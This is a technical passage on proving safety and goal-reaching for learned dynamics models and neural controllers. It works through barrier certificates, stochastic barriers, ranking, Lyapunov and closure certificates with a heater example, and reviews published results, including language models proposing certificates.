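The inequality has to be strict. If dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³, the gradient of B is 0 at x = 0, so its product with dx/dt is also 0, yet B changes from negative to positive as the state passes through that point.

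In discrete time, checking only the boundary does not prove safety, because a trajectory can jump over it. The heater network with the spike maps the boundary points 2 and −2 to 1.3 and −1.6, just as the original does. But it maps x = 1.505, where B is −1.73, to 3.2525, where B is 6.58. The step condition therefore has to hold throughout the region where B ≤ 0.

The boundary check in continuous time is hard if B is a neural network, because it multiplies the network's gradient by the dynamics. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such verification had not scaled beyond simple linear control functions. They start from a known physical model and a control envelope, a set of actions already proved safe in each state. A checker then only has to show that the network controller always picks an action from the envelope. They proved safety without a time limit for some scenarios of an aircraft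 collision-avoidance benchmark. This method needs equations from physics, so an engineer with only a learned model would first have to find an envelope for it.

### Finding a certificate with sums of squares

Checking x² − 4 took a few lines, but someone had to find it first. The classical search fixes a template, such as all polynomials of degree 4, and looks for coefficients that satisfy the barrier conditions. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set.

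Testing directly whether a polynomial is never negative is hard, so the search requires the polynomial to equal a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger property but easier to test. The standard test, described in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026), is to write the polynomial as m(x)ᵀ W m(x), where m(x) lists the terms 1, x, x² and so on, and look for a matrix W that is positive semidefinite, meaning that yᵀWy ≥ 0 for every vector y. This is a convex problem, which solvers handle efficiently.

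For the heater, suppose the solver has to show that x² − 4 never increases along a trajectory, so that x² − f̂(x)² ≥ 0. Up to x = 1 the difference is 0.36x² = (0.6x)², which is a square. Above 1 it is 0.75x² − 0.3x − 0.09. This polynomial is negative between −0.2 and 0.6, so it is not a sum of squares, but it only has to be non-negative for x ≥ 1. The solver can write it as

0.75(x − 1)² + 0.36 + 1.2·(x − 1).

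Every term is non-negative for x ≥ 1. The factor 1.2 is a multiplier, which in general can be any sum of squares. Putinar's theorem guarantees that such a form exists for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitable bounded set, although the multipliers may need a very high degree.

"Never increases" is more than the step condition requires. The step condition itself follows from

λ(x)·B(x) − B(f̂(x)) ≥ 0, with λ(x) ≥ 0,

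because then B(x) ≤ 0 forces B(f̂(x)) ≤ 0. Here the solver has to find λ and B together, and their product makes the problem non-convex. Ren and Zhao use the continuous-time version, which has the same difficulty. The usual shortcut fixes λ in advance, and λ = 1 gives "never increases".

The sunny room, which follows f̂(x) + 0.2, shows the drawback of this shortcut. It is safe and settles at x = 1, one degree too warm. A quadratic B that never increases along its trajectories must have its lowest point at x = 1, so B grows with distance from 1. The start −2 is three degrees away and the unsafe state 3 is two degrees away, so B cannot be at most 0 at −2 and positive at 3, and no quadratic certificate exists for λ = 1. For λ = 0.8, x² − 4 works, because the expression above becomes 0.16(x − 1)² + 0.6 up to x = 1 and 0.55x² − 0.5x + 0.55 beyond, and both are positive everywhere.

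### A learner that proposes and a checker that refutes

Abate describes another way to search, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes a function and a checker tries to prove that it meets the conditions by looking for a state where one fails. The learner is usually a neural network that represents B, trained on a finite set of sample states with a loss that is positive wherever a condition fails. The checker is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of formulas. For the step condition, the solver looks for an x with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f̂(x)) > 0. If it finds one, the learner adds that x to the samples and trains again.

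Suppose the learner fits functions of the form x² − c to the heater and begins with the starts −1, 0 and 1 and the unsafe states −4 and 4:

| Round | Proposal | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² − 10 | Fails at the unsafe state 3, where B = −1 |
| 2 | x² − 2 | Fails at the start 2, where B = 2 |
| 3 | x² − 5 | No violation exists |

In the last round, B ≤ 0 means |x| ≤ 2.24, and the next state lies between −1.79 and 1.42, so all three conditions hold.

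The learner can be unreliable because only the checker's answer counts as proof. The checker needs the model's exact formula, which a learned network's weights supply. Abate and colleagues released FOSSIL, a tool that runs this loop between learner and checker and also searches for Lyapunov functions. The loop may never end, and the checker may run out of time on a large network.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. Its loss bounds the violations of the barrier conditions over whole sets of states instead of single points, so a loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate is valid. Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to train controllers, but only for a fixed time horizon.

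### Why failing to find a certificate proves nothing

Every safe model has a barrier certificate, because the states it can reach from its initial states form an invariant set. The function B that is 0 on those states and 1 on all others is a certificate, but writing it down requires the exact reachable set. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) calls the existence of a certificate necessary and sufficient for safety.

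A practical search covers only one family of functions, which may contain no certificate. The heater model is safe, but no linear function can prove it, because a linear B that is positive at both −3 and 3 is also positive at 0, a starting state where B must not be positive.

No family of certificates that a program can list and check one by one covers every safe ReLU network. If one did, a program could search it for a certificate while a second program simulated the network exactly from a single known start and watched for a violation. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given network is safe. Bournez and colleagues proved that no program can decide this for every network when safety must hold over unlimited time. When a search fails, the model may therefore be unsafe, or it may be safe with a certificate outside the family.

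### Looking back several steps

Simple functions can serve as certificates more often if the step condition assumes more. In k-induction, the starts condition requires B to be at most 0 at the first K states of every trajectory, and the step condition requires that if B is at most 0 at K states in a row, it is also at most 0 at the next state. The proof is still by induction, but each step uses the previous K states instead of one.

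Suppose a thermostat overcorrects, so that x⁺ = −0.9x, and only x ≥ 3 is unsafe. A linear B that is at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the unsafe states is at most 0 for all x up to some value between 2 and 3. The ordinary step condition then fails at x = −10, because the next state is 9, where B is positive. No trajectory from the starting states reaches −10, but the condition must hold there too.

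With K = 2, the function B(x) = x − 2 works. An initial state x is at most 2, and its successor, −0.9x, is at most 1.8. If x ≤ 2, the state two steps later, 0.81x, is at most 1.62. The state −10 no longer violates the condition, which does not apply because B is already positive at its successor, 9.

Samari and colleagues describe a variant that lets B rise by a bounded amount at single steps, as long as it has no net rise over any K consecutive steps. Both variants give simpler functions but make the checks harder, since a checker has to bound up to K chained copies of the network. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that for every K a system is safe exactly when a K-inductive certificate exists. A larger K therefore does not make more systems provable in principle. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates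 for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses several functions instead of one, which also widens the choice of templates.

### Certificates for noisy models

With random noise, xₖ₊₁ = f̂(xₖ) + vₖ, the question is how likely the trajectory is to stay safe. A stochastic barrier function comes with two numbers, η and β, and meets four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state.
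- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- E[B(f̂(x) + v)] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe state, where E is the average over the noise.

The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

1 − (η + βN).

Suppose each trajectory stops at the first state it reaches outside the safe set. The average of B over all trajectories is at most η at the start and rises by at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most η + βN. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 on every trajectory that has left. The share of trajectories that have left therefore cannot exceed the average of B, so it is at most η + βN.

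Suppose the heater has Gaussian noise v with standard deviation 0.1 and starts within 0.5 degrees of the target. We can use B(x) = x²/9, which reaches 1 at three degrees from the target. For these starts, B is at most 0.25/9, so η ≈ 0.028. The average of (f̂(x) + v)² is f̂(x)² + 0.01, and f̂(x)² is at most x², so β = 0.01/9 ≈ 0.0011. The lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.96 for 10 steps and 0.86 for 100. It reaches zero at 875 steps, so it gives no guarantee for 1,000 steps.

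The actual risk is much smaller than the bound. Up to x = 1, each step multiplies the room's temperature error by 0.8, so the temperature settles into fluctuations with a standard deviation of about 0.17 degrees, and three degrees is about 18 standard deviations. The bound is weak because it adds the full β at every step, although B rises on average only when the room is within 0.17 degrees of the set temperature, where it is far from danger.

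A different barrier function removes most of the looseness in the quadratic bound. For B(x) = exp(9x² − 81), which also reaches 1 at three degrees, the standard formula for Gaussian averages gives η ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁵ and β ≈ 7 × 10⁻³⁷. The chance of leaving within 1,000 steps is then below 10⁻³³. This result relies on the Gaussian distribution's thin tails, whereas the quadratic bound holds for any zero-mean noise with the same variance. Sum-of-squares programs search only among polynomials, so they would not find the exponential.

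### Why the guarantee needs a horizon

If the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, no choice of B gives a positive lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time. Gaussian noise can take any value, so there is some chance at every step of a jump out of the set. If p is the smallest such chance over all safe states, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. For the heater, p is about 10⁻¹⁹⁷, which occurs when the predicted next state is 0 and the noise has to exceed 30 standard deviations.

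Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that if B never increases on average, so that β = 0, the bound 1 − η would hold over unlimited time, so in this setting it can only be zero. Researchers later added the allowance β, which gives a useful bound over a finite horizon but not over an unlimited one.

For engineering purposes, 10¹⁹⁷ steps may be as good as having no time limit. But that figure depends on Gaussian noise, which is an approximation, and nobody has measured a heater's noise at 30 standard deviations. If the noise has a hard limit, the deterministic method applies again. With noise of at most 0.4 degrees, any state between −2 and 2 leads to a state between −2 and 1.7, so x² − 4 proves safety without a time limit.

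### Neural dynamics models with noise

In 2022, Mazouz and colleagues applied stochastic barrier functions to models that are themselves neural networks. They wrote that they knew of no other work on the safety verification of such models with which to compare theirs. The method has three stages:

1. Divide the safe set into regions, and use α-CROWN to enclose the network in each region between two linear functions.
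2. Replace the network's output in each region by a free variable y that may lie anywhere between the two linear functions. The average of B(y + v) is then a polynomial in y, because the averages of the powers of Gaussian noise are known constants.
3. Let a sum-of-squares program choose the coefficients of B, together with η and β, so that η + βN is as small as possible.

The polynomial must have degree at least 2, because a linear function that is never negative is constant, and a constant that is at least 1 on the unsafe states gives no useful bound. Mazouz and colleagues used degree 4.

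They trained ten ReLU networks to imitate closed-loop systems. Four model a pendulum, two a cart that balances a pole, three a wheeled robot called Husky that must stay in its lane, and one a double pendulum called Acrobot. The table gives each network's result for its finest partition. The "last useful step" column is calculated from their figures.

| Network (layers × units) | State variables | Regions | β | Bound | Minutes | Last useful step | Bound with added controller |
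|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 × 64 | 2 | 480 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.4 | About 200 | Not needed |
| Pendulum, 2 × 64 | 2 | 480 | 0.079 | 0.919 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.999 |
| Pendulum, 3 × 64 | 2 | 480 | 0.211 | 0.788 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum, 5 × 64 | 2 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 6 | 2 | 0.951 |
| Cart and pole, 1 × 128 | 4 | 3,840 | 0.385 | 0.599 | 225 | 2 | 0.985 |
| Cart and pole, 2 × 128 | 4 | 3,840 | 0.666 | 0.331 | 225 | 1 | 0.997 |
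| Husky, 1 × 256 | 4 | 4,800 | 0.347 | 0.539 | 346 | 2 | 0.953 |
| Husky, 2 × 256 | 4 | 4,800 | 0.415 | 0.384 | 401 | 1 | 0.951 |
| Husky, 1 × 512 | 5 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 171 | None | 0.951 |
| Acrobot, 1 × 512 | 6 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 | 26 | 1 | 0.951 |

Mazouz and colleagues do not state the horizon N behind these bounds. Their appendix mentions 100 steps, but only for simulated trajectories. The figures fit only N = 1. For the two-layer pendulum model, β = 0.079 and the bound is 0.919, so η + 0.079N = 0.081. N = 1 gives η = 0.002, but any larger N makes η negative, which the method does not allow. Unless the β column contains something other than the β in the formula, the bounds cover a single step, which for the Husky is a tenth of a second.

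These certificates weaken quickly over longer horizons. The two-layer pendulum's bound falls to 0.60 for five steps and 0.21 for ten, and after twelve steps it gives no guarantee. The one-layer pendulum's bound is still 0.95 at ten steps and about 0.5 at a hundred. Repeating the search with the longer N in its objective could give better bounds, because the solver would then increase η to reduce β.

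Finer partitions improve the bounds but greatly increase the computation time. For the one-layer cart and pole, going from 960 to 3,840 regions raised the bound from 0.375 to 0.599 and the time from 18 to 225 minutes. Using constant limits in each region instead of linear functions gave much worse bounds, such as 0.468 instead of 0.995 for the one-layer pendulum with 120 regions. Mazouz and colleagues identify the partition as the bottleneck because the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

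If the bound is too low, the method adds a correction to the model's input. It computes β separately for each region and corrects only the regions where β is too large. In those regions, a linear program chooses the input that moves the predicted next state as close as possible to the point where B is lowest. For the two-layer pendulum model, the correction was active in every region of a 120-region partition but in only 24% of the regions of a 480-region partition.

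The correction brings β down to about 10⁻⁶, so the bounds in the last column fall by only about 0.001 over 1,000 steps and 0.01 over 10,000. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from η. These guarantees are for the model with the correction, so they depend on the corrected inputs having the effect that the model predicts.

### Functions that are constant on each region

A polynomial barrier function can give a weak bound when the safe set has a difficult shape. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simple two-variable system, x⁺ = 0.5x + v, whose safe set is not convex. A polynomial of degree 30 took 197 seconds and gave a lower bound of only 0.075 on the probability of staying safe for ten steps. A neural barrier function gave 0.93 but took an hour. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*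 (2022) explains how to verify such a function using linear bounds on the network.

The 2024 method gives B a constant value bᵢ on each region i. The average of B at the next step is then the sum of these constants, each weighted by the probability of landing in its region. The checker only has to bound these probabilities, and a linear program finds the best constants. On the same example, this method also gave 0.93 and took 69 seconds. Its tests include neural dynamics models and systems with up to eight state variables. The method still has to partition the state space.

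### Language models that propose certificates

Only the checker has to be reliable, so the proposals can come from anywhere. Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to propose a polynomial B from a description of a continuous-time system. A solver then checks the proposal. Because B is already fixed, the product of λ and B is linear in λ, and the check is a convex problem.

They produced the 100,000 training examples backwards. They first picked a random polynomial B and then built a system along which B falls, by setting the rate of change to −∇B plus a term at right angles to ∇B. They made 1,000 test systems in the same way and compared the language model with FOSSIL 2.0 and with PENBMI, a solver that searches for λ and B together:

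| State variables | Language model | FOSSIL 2.0 | PENBMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 73.9% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| All | 61.0% | 58.7% | 36.4% |
| Average time | 1.8 s | 14.3 s | 24.5 s |

The language model outperforms the other tools only on systems with four or more variables. Unlike the other tools, it was also trained on systems from the same generator as the test systems. Ren and Zhao built each of the 1,000 test systems from a valid certificate, so all of them are safe. Every failure in the table is therefore a safe system for which the search found no proof.

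*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) used general-purpose language models, without fine-tuning, to find barrier certificates. The benchmark contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and in 68 of them the language model must also design the controller. One program looks up similar solved problems, another proposes a certificate, and a third tests it on 5,000 sample points before passing it to an SMT solver. Counterexamples go into the next prompt. With this loop, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17. Both models have since had several successors.

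Some of the problems are easy. In one discrete-time example, the next state is (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), so the state shrinks to a hundredth of its size each step. The language model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. In the starting states, x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ at most 0.55, so B is at most −0.0375. In the unsafe states, x₁ is at least 0.45 and x₂ at least 0.6, so B is at least 0.0625.

The systems in these two studies are all defined by explicit equations, not learned networks. A language model could also propose a B for a neural dynamics model, but a checker would then have to bound the network on every region, a step that took Mazouz and colleagues hours.

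### When the order of states does the work

Structure in the dynamics can remove the need to cover the state space. A system is monotone if increasing any state variable never decreases any variable of the next state. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems whose unsafe sets are upper closed, meaning that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate.

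For the heater, this reduces checking the step condition to one evaluation of the model. The heater's map has slopes 0.8 and 0.5, so it is monotone. Suppose that only x ≥ 3 is unsafe, and take B(x) = x − 2. Every state up to 2 then leads to a next state of at most f̂(2) = 1.3, so the condition holds for the whole region, including states a hundred degrees too cold.

With more variables, the region where B ≤ 0 has a boundary instead of a single end point, and a checker has to evaluate the system at finitely many places along it. Under mild assumptions on the partition, the number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues trained neural certificates this way for a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. They needed only a simulator they could query at any state, so the method would also work on a learned model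 without access to its weights.

The proof then depends on the assumption of monotonicity, which Alavi and colleagues take from prior knowledge, such as the physics of traffic. Training does not guarantee that a network is monotone. The heater network with the spike still returns 1.3 at x = 2, so the single evaluation succeeds. But its output falls from 3.2525 at x = 1.505 to 1.055 at x = 1.51, so it is not monotone, and the start 1.505 leads directly to an unsafe state. Before relying on the shortcut, an engineer would have to bound the network's slopes and show that none is negative.

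## Ranking and Lyapunov functions, which prove that a goal is reached

The barrier certificate x² − 4 proves that the heated room never gets three degrees off its set temperature. The same function is also a barrier certificate for the sunny room, which follows f̂(x) + 0.2 and settles one degree too warm, so it cannot prove that a room ever becomes comfortable. Proving that requires a quantity that measures progress towards the goal.

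### Why getting closer is not enough

From x = 2, the sunny room's error after k steps is 1 + 1/2ᵏ. The error falls at every step but stays above 1, so it never reaches the goal of 0.5. Each fall is half as large as the one before, so all the falls together add up to only one degree. A ranking function rules this out by requiring every fall to be at least a fixed size.

Let G be the goal, and let W be an invariant set that contains the starting states, such as the set where a barrier certificate is at most 0. A function V is a ranking function if there are numbers m and ε > 0 such that

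- V(x) ≥ m for every state x in W;
- V(x) − V(f̂(x)) ≥ ε for every state x in W that is outside G.

Suppose a trajectory is outside G at steps 0 to n − 1. By step n, V has fallen n times by at least ε, so V(xₙ) ≤ V(x₀) − nε. Since V(xₙ) is at least m, n can be at most (V(x₀) − m)/ε. The trajectory therefore reaches G within (V(x₀) − m)/ε steps, a deadline that the requirement did not include. The lower bound m is as important as ε. If a room's temperature x rises by 0.1 degrees at every step, −x falls by 0.1 each time, but it has no lower bound and the room keeps getting hotter.

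For the heater, V(x) = |x| works. Outside the goal, each step lowers V by 0.2|x| > 0.1 when x ≤ 1, and by 0.5x − 0.3 > 0.2 when x > 1. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0, every start reaches the goal within 2/0.1 = 20 steps. Using ln|x| instead gives a tighter bound. Each step multiplies |x| by at most 0.8, so ln|x| falls by at least 0.223. Going from |x| = 2 to 0.5 requires a total fall of 1.386, and 1.386/0.223 ≈ 6.2, so every start reaches the goal by step 7. The coldest start takes exactly seven steps. The logarithm has no lower bound near 0, but this doesn't matter because the count stops at the goal.

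The factor 0.8 also applies inside the goal, so no trajectory leaves the goal after entering it. The goal is therefore invariant as well, which a ranking function alone does not prove.

The heater network with the spike has no ranking function. Between 1.50 and 1.505, its next state rises from 1.05 to 3.2525, so at some point in between, about x = 1.50102, the next state equals the present one. A room that starts exactly there stays there forever, so V cannot decrease. Simulation would miss this even if a tester guessed the state, because the map's slope there is about 440. Each step multiplies the rounding error by that factor, and the simulated room drifts away after a few steps.

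### Lyapunov functions

Aleksandr Lyapunov developed his method in the 1890s to study whether moving bodies return to equilibrium after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and V(f̂(x)) < V(x) at every state x except the equilibrium. One can think of V as energy that the system keeps losing. The decrease per step has no fixed minimum ε, because the decreases must shrink toward zero as the state approaches the equilibrium.

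The sunny room's error also falls without a fixed ε, and the room never becomes comfortable. But x² is not a Lyapunov function here, because a Lyapunov function has to fall at every state except the equilibrium, and x² does not fall at x = 1, where the state does not change. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function, V and f̂ are continuous, and the trajectory stays in a closed and bounded set. If V levelled off at some value c > 0, the trajectory would stay among states where V is at least c. On these states V(x) − V(f̂(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum, and V would have to fall by at least that much at every step, which is impossible. So V tends to 0 and the state tends to the equilibrium.

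The same argument turns a Lyapunov function into a ranking function for any goal that surrounds the equilibrium. For the heater, x² falls by at least 0.36 · 0.5² = 0.09 at every step outside the goal, which gives a deadline of 4/0.09, or 44 steps. Each kind of function also proves something that the other does not:

| | Ranking function | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A set of states | One equilibrium |
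| Required fall | At least ε outside the goal | Any positive amount, except at the equilibrium |
| Proves | Arrival by a definite step | Convergence, and that trajectories starting close stay close |
| Leaves open | What happens after arrival | Whether the state ever equals the equilibrium |

A ranking function can exist where no continuous Lyapunov function does. The robot that turns by ½(1 − cos θ) radians at each step always comes back to heading 0, but heading 0 is not stable, so no continuous Lyapunov function can prove that it converges. The angle left to turn, 2π − θ, is still a ranking function for getting within half a radian of heading 0. It falls by at least 0.061 at every step while the robot is farther away than that, so the robot gets there within 94 steps.

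### Models that are stable by construction

Instead of searching for a Lyapunov function after training, one can build the network so that it always has one. Kolter and Manek (2019) did this for continuous-time models in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*. They train two networks together, a free network g that proposes a rate of change and a network V whose structure gives it a single minimum, at 0. The model's rate of change is

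f̂(x) = g(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·g(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

∇V·g is the rate at which V would change if the state followed g. If this rate is at most −αV, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction subtracts just enough of a multiple of ∇V from g to make the rate exactly −αV. V therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−αt) for any weights, so convergence needs no separate check.

With V = x² and α = 0.4, the formula leaves the continuous heater unchanged, because its x² already falls at least as fast as the formula requires. If the free network's output were g(x) = 0.1x, which describes a room that keeps warming up, the correction would subtract 0.3x and give −0.2x.

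The drawback is that the model converges to 0 even if the real system does not. In continuous time the sunny room has the rate g(x) = 0.2 − 0.2x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1), which is zero at x = 1. For every x between 0 and 1.67, the formula replaces this rate with −0.2x, which removes the sun's heating. The corrected model reaches the goal even though the real room stays one degree too warm. A different V would not help, because in one dimension any V with its only minimum at 0 forces the model to cool at x = 1. For the same reason, such a model cannot represent a system that has two resting states or cycles forever. A liveness proof for such a network is therefore only as reliable as the engineer's prior belief that the real system is stable at 0.

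Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2021) replaces the single equilibrium with a set such as a cycle. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2020) handles discrete time, where a correction along the gradient can overshoot. One of its methods therefore multiplies the proposed next state g(x) by γ, the smaller of 1 and βV(x)/V(g(x)), where β < 1. Because V is convex and zero at 0, V(γg(x)) ≤ γV(g(x)) ≤ βV(x). This can shrink the proposed state more than necessary. For V = x², β = 0.64 and a proposal of 1.1x, it gives 0.58x, although 0.8x would satisfy the same bound.

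### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

One function can prove safety and arrival together. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use what they call a reach-while-avoid certificate. It is a function V, bounded from below, with numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state;
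- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- V(x) − V(f̂(x)) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

From a start state, V can only fall until the trajectory reaches the goal, so it never climbs to α. It also cannot fall forever, so the trajectory must reach the goal. For the heater, V = |x| meets all three conditions with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 0.1. The region where V ≤ β serves as W, so no separate barrier certificate is needed. The conditions no longer apply after arrival, so a model that jumped from the goal into the unsafe set would still satisfy them. Docking a spacecraft ends on arrival, so this does not matter there, but a heater also needs the proof that its goal is invariant.

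Mandal and colleagues applied this to a small spacecraft that uses thrusters to approach another one in a plane. Its state is two positions and two velocities, and it must obey the speed limit of the ARCH-COMP docking benchmark, which no tool could decide. The equations of motion are known, and only the controller is a neural network. In 4,000 simulated trials per network, controllers of moderate size almost always docked, typically within 50 to 60 steps, but many broke the speed limit. One network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but was safe in only 5% of trials.

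A learner then trained the controller and V together, both as small ReLU networks, while a checker used the verifier Marabou to find counterexamples. Mandal and colleagues added two techniques. The first is a filter around V that returns a fixed low value on the goal and a fixed high value on the unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn values for the remaining states. Without the filter, only one of 25 runs produced a verified certificate within twelve hours, and that run used the smallest set of starting states.

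The other technique chains certificates. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the goal from a small square of starting points. The next controller, with its own certificate, only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers, so it can start from a larger square. The spacecraft switches controllers as it passes from region to region, and the whole journey takes finitely many steps because each stage does.

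| Starts up to | One filtered certificate | Chain of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m in each direction | Succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, 1.9 hours on average | Not needed |
| 3 m | 2 of 5 | 2 stages, 2.6 hours |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 2 stages, 3.0 hours |
| 8 m | Not tried | 4 stages, 6.3 hours |
| 11 m | Not tried | 5 stages, 7.7 hours |

Every run of the last stage succeeded in these chains. The reported times slightly understate the total time because they count only the fastest run of each earlier stage. The original benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away, so a distance of 11 metres leaves most of the problem unsolved.

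The proofs also give no useful deadline for reaching the goal. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V may take up to ten million steps to fall by one unit. A larger ε would give a tighter deadline but make V harder to train.

### Two quantities that take turns falling

A spacecraft sometimes has to move away from its docking target before it can turn round, so its distance to the target cannot serve as a ranking function. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore checked a weaker condition in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion study of the same docking problem. After k steps, either the distance or the speed must have fallen by more than ε. They measured both as sums of absolute values to keep the formulas linear.

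Checking k steps ahead is a form of k-induction, as for barrier certificates. In many regions, the original controller, with two layers of 256 units, failed for every k they tried, because the spacecraft drifted away from its target for many steps. They retrained the controller as a much smaller network, with a reward for reducing the distance used in the proof, and the spacecraft's paths became more direct. They then split the positions up to 25 metres and the velocities up to 0.2 metres per second into 71 regions, and Marabou proved the condition in all of them. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Regions near the target took longest.

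The condition guarantees that the spacecraft moves closer at some point. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by ε repeatedly until it was negative, which is impossible. As Mandal and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the spacecraft docks. For example, if a system's distance and speed alternate between (2, 1) and (1, 2), one of the two numbers falls by 1 at every step, but the system never reaches its goal.

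To complete the proof, they propose to show that whenever the distance starts to fall, it has fallen by at least ε within k steps. They leave this to future work, but the formula as written would not be enough either. The alternating system satisfies it, because its distance falls from 2 to 1 each time it starts to fall. The proof also needs a condition that prevents the system from undoing this progress.

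### Returning again and again

Some systems must reach a goal repeatedly. A patrol robot, for example, has to return to its charger infinitely often, which is written □◇g in LTL. Suppose that whenever the heated room is within half a degree of its target, someone opens the door to a hot kitchen, which adds 1.5 degrees. The room never settles, but |x| still proves that it returns to within half a degree of the target infinitely often. Outside that range, |x| falls by at least 0.1 at every step, so the room always returns after finitely many steps. Inside the range, |x| may rise. *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) calls such a function a Büchi ranking function.

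Settling in the goal permanently, written ◇□g, means that the room is outside the goal only finitely often. A function can prove this if it is bounded below, falls by at least η at every step from a state outside the goal, and never rises at any other step. The number of steps from outside the goal is then at most the function's total possible fall divided by η.

To prove a safety or liveness requirement, one can run an automaton for its violations alongside the model and show that the pair visits the marked states only finitely often. The requirements such automata can express are called ω-regular properties.

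An early method used barrier certificates to prove that the pair can never take some transition that every violation needs. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) describes this as conservative. In the heater example, the room starting from x = −2 is outside the goal for seven states in a row, so the automaton visits its marked state seven times. These visits are harmless, but they make it impossible to prove that the automaton never visits that state. A later method proved that the number of visits stays below a limit, but the user had to guess the limit.

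Ranking conditions avoid the guess, but they are conservative in another way. They apply to one step at a time, so a single function has to account for everything that happens between two visits. Suppose one heater warms three rooms in turn, and we measure progress by the number of rooms still waiting and the temperature error in the current room. When a room is done, the number of rooms waiting falls, but the error may jump from near 0 to 2. A weighted sum still works, such as three times the number of rooms waiting plus the error. With several interacting quantities, the right combination may be far more complicated than the quantities themselves, and a search among simple functions will miss it.

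Another valid test is that one quantity or the other falls between every earlier state and every later state, however many steps lie between them. Checking only single steps is not enough, because the alternating system passes that check and makes no progress. It fails the full test because two steps after (2, 1) it is at (2, 1) again, and neither number has fallen. The three rooms pass because, over any stretch of time, either the number of waiting rooms has fallen or it is unchanged and the error has fallen.

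This follows from Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a trajectory made infinitely many visits, and label each pair of visits with a quantity that fell between them. By the theorem, some infinite subset of the visits has the same label on every pair. That quantity would then fall by a fixed amount infinitely often, which is impossible because it has a lower bound.

### Certificates on pairs of states

A closure certificate puts this into a form that a program can search for. It is a function T(x, y) of two states that is at least 0 whenever the model can get from x to y. The conditions, as Nadali, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Closure Certificates*, state them, are

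- T(x, f̂(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- if T(f̂(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

By induction, T(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y on the trajectory from x. The model is therefore safe if, for some δ > 0, T(x, y) ≤ −δ for every start state x and unsafe state y. To prove that the model visits a set F only finitely often, T must be bounded and meet a third condition. For every start state x₀ and all states y and y′ in F, if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, y′) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, y′) ≤ T(x₀, y) − δ. Each further visit to F lowers T(x₀, ·) by at least δ, but T(x₀, ·) stays at least 0 on states that the trajectory reaches, so the visits must end.

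For the heater, let F be the states outside the goal, and let T(x, y) = |y| if |y| ≤ 0.8|x|, and −1 otherwise. The first condition holds because |f̂(x)| ≤ 0.8|x|. The second holds because if |y| ≤ 0.8|f̂(x)|, then |y| ≤ 0.8|x| too. If the system visits y in F and later y′ in F, then |y′| ≤ 0.8|y|. Since |y| ≥ 0.5 outside the goal, T falls by at least 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1.

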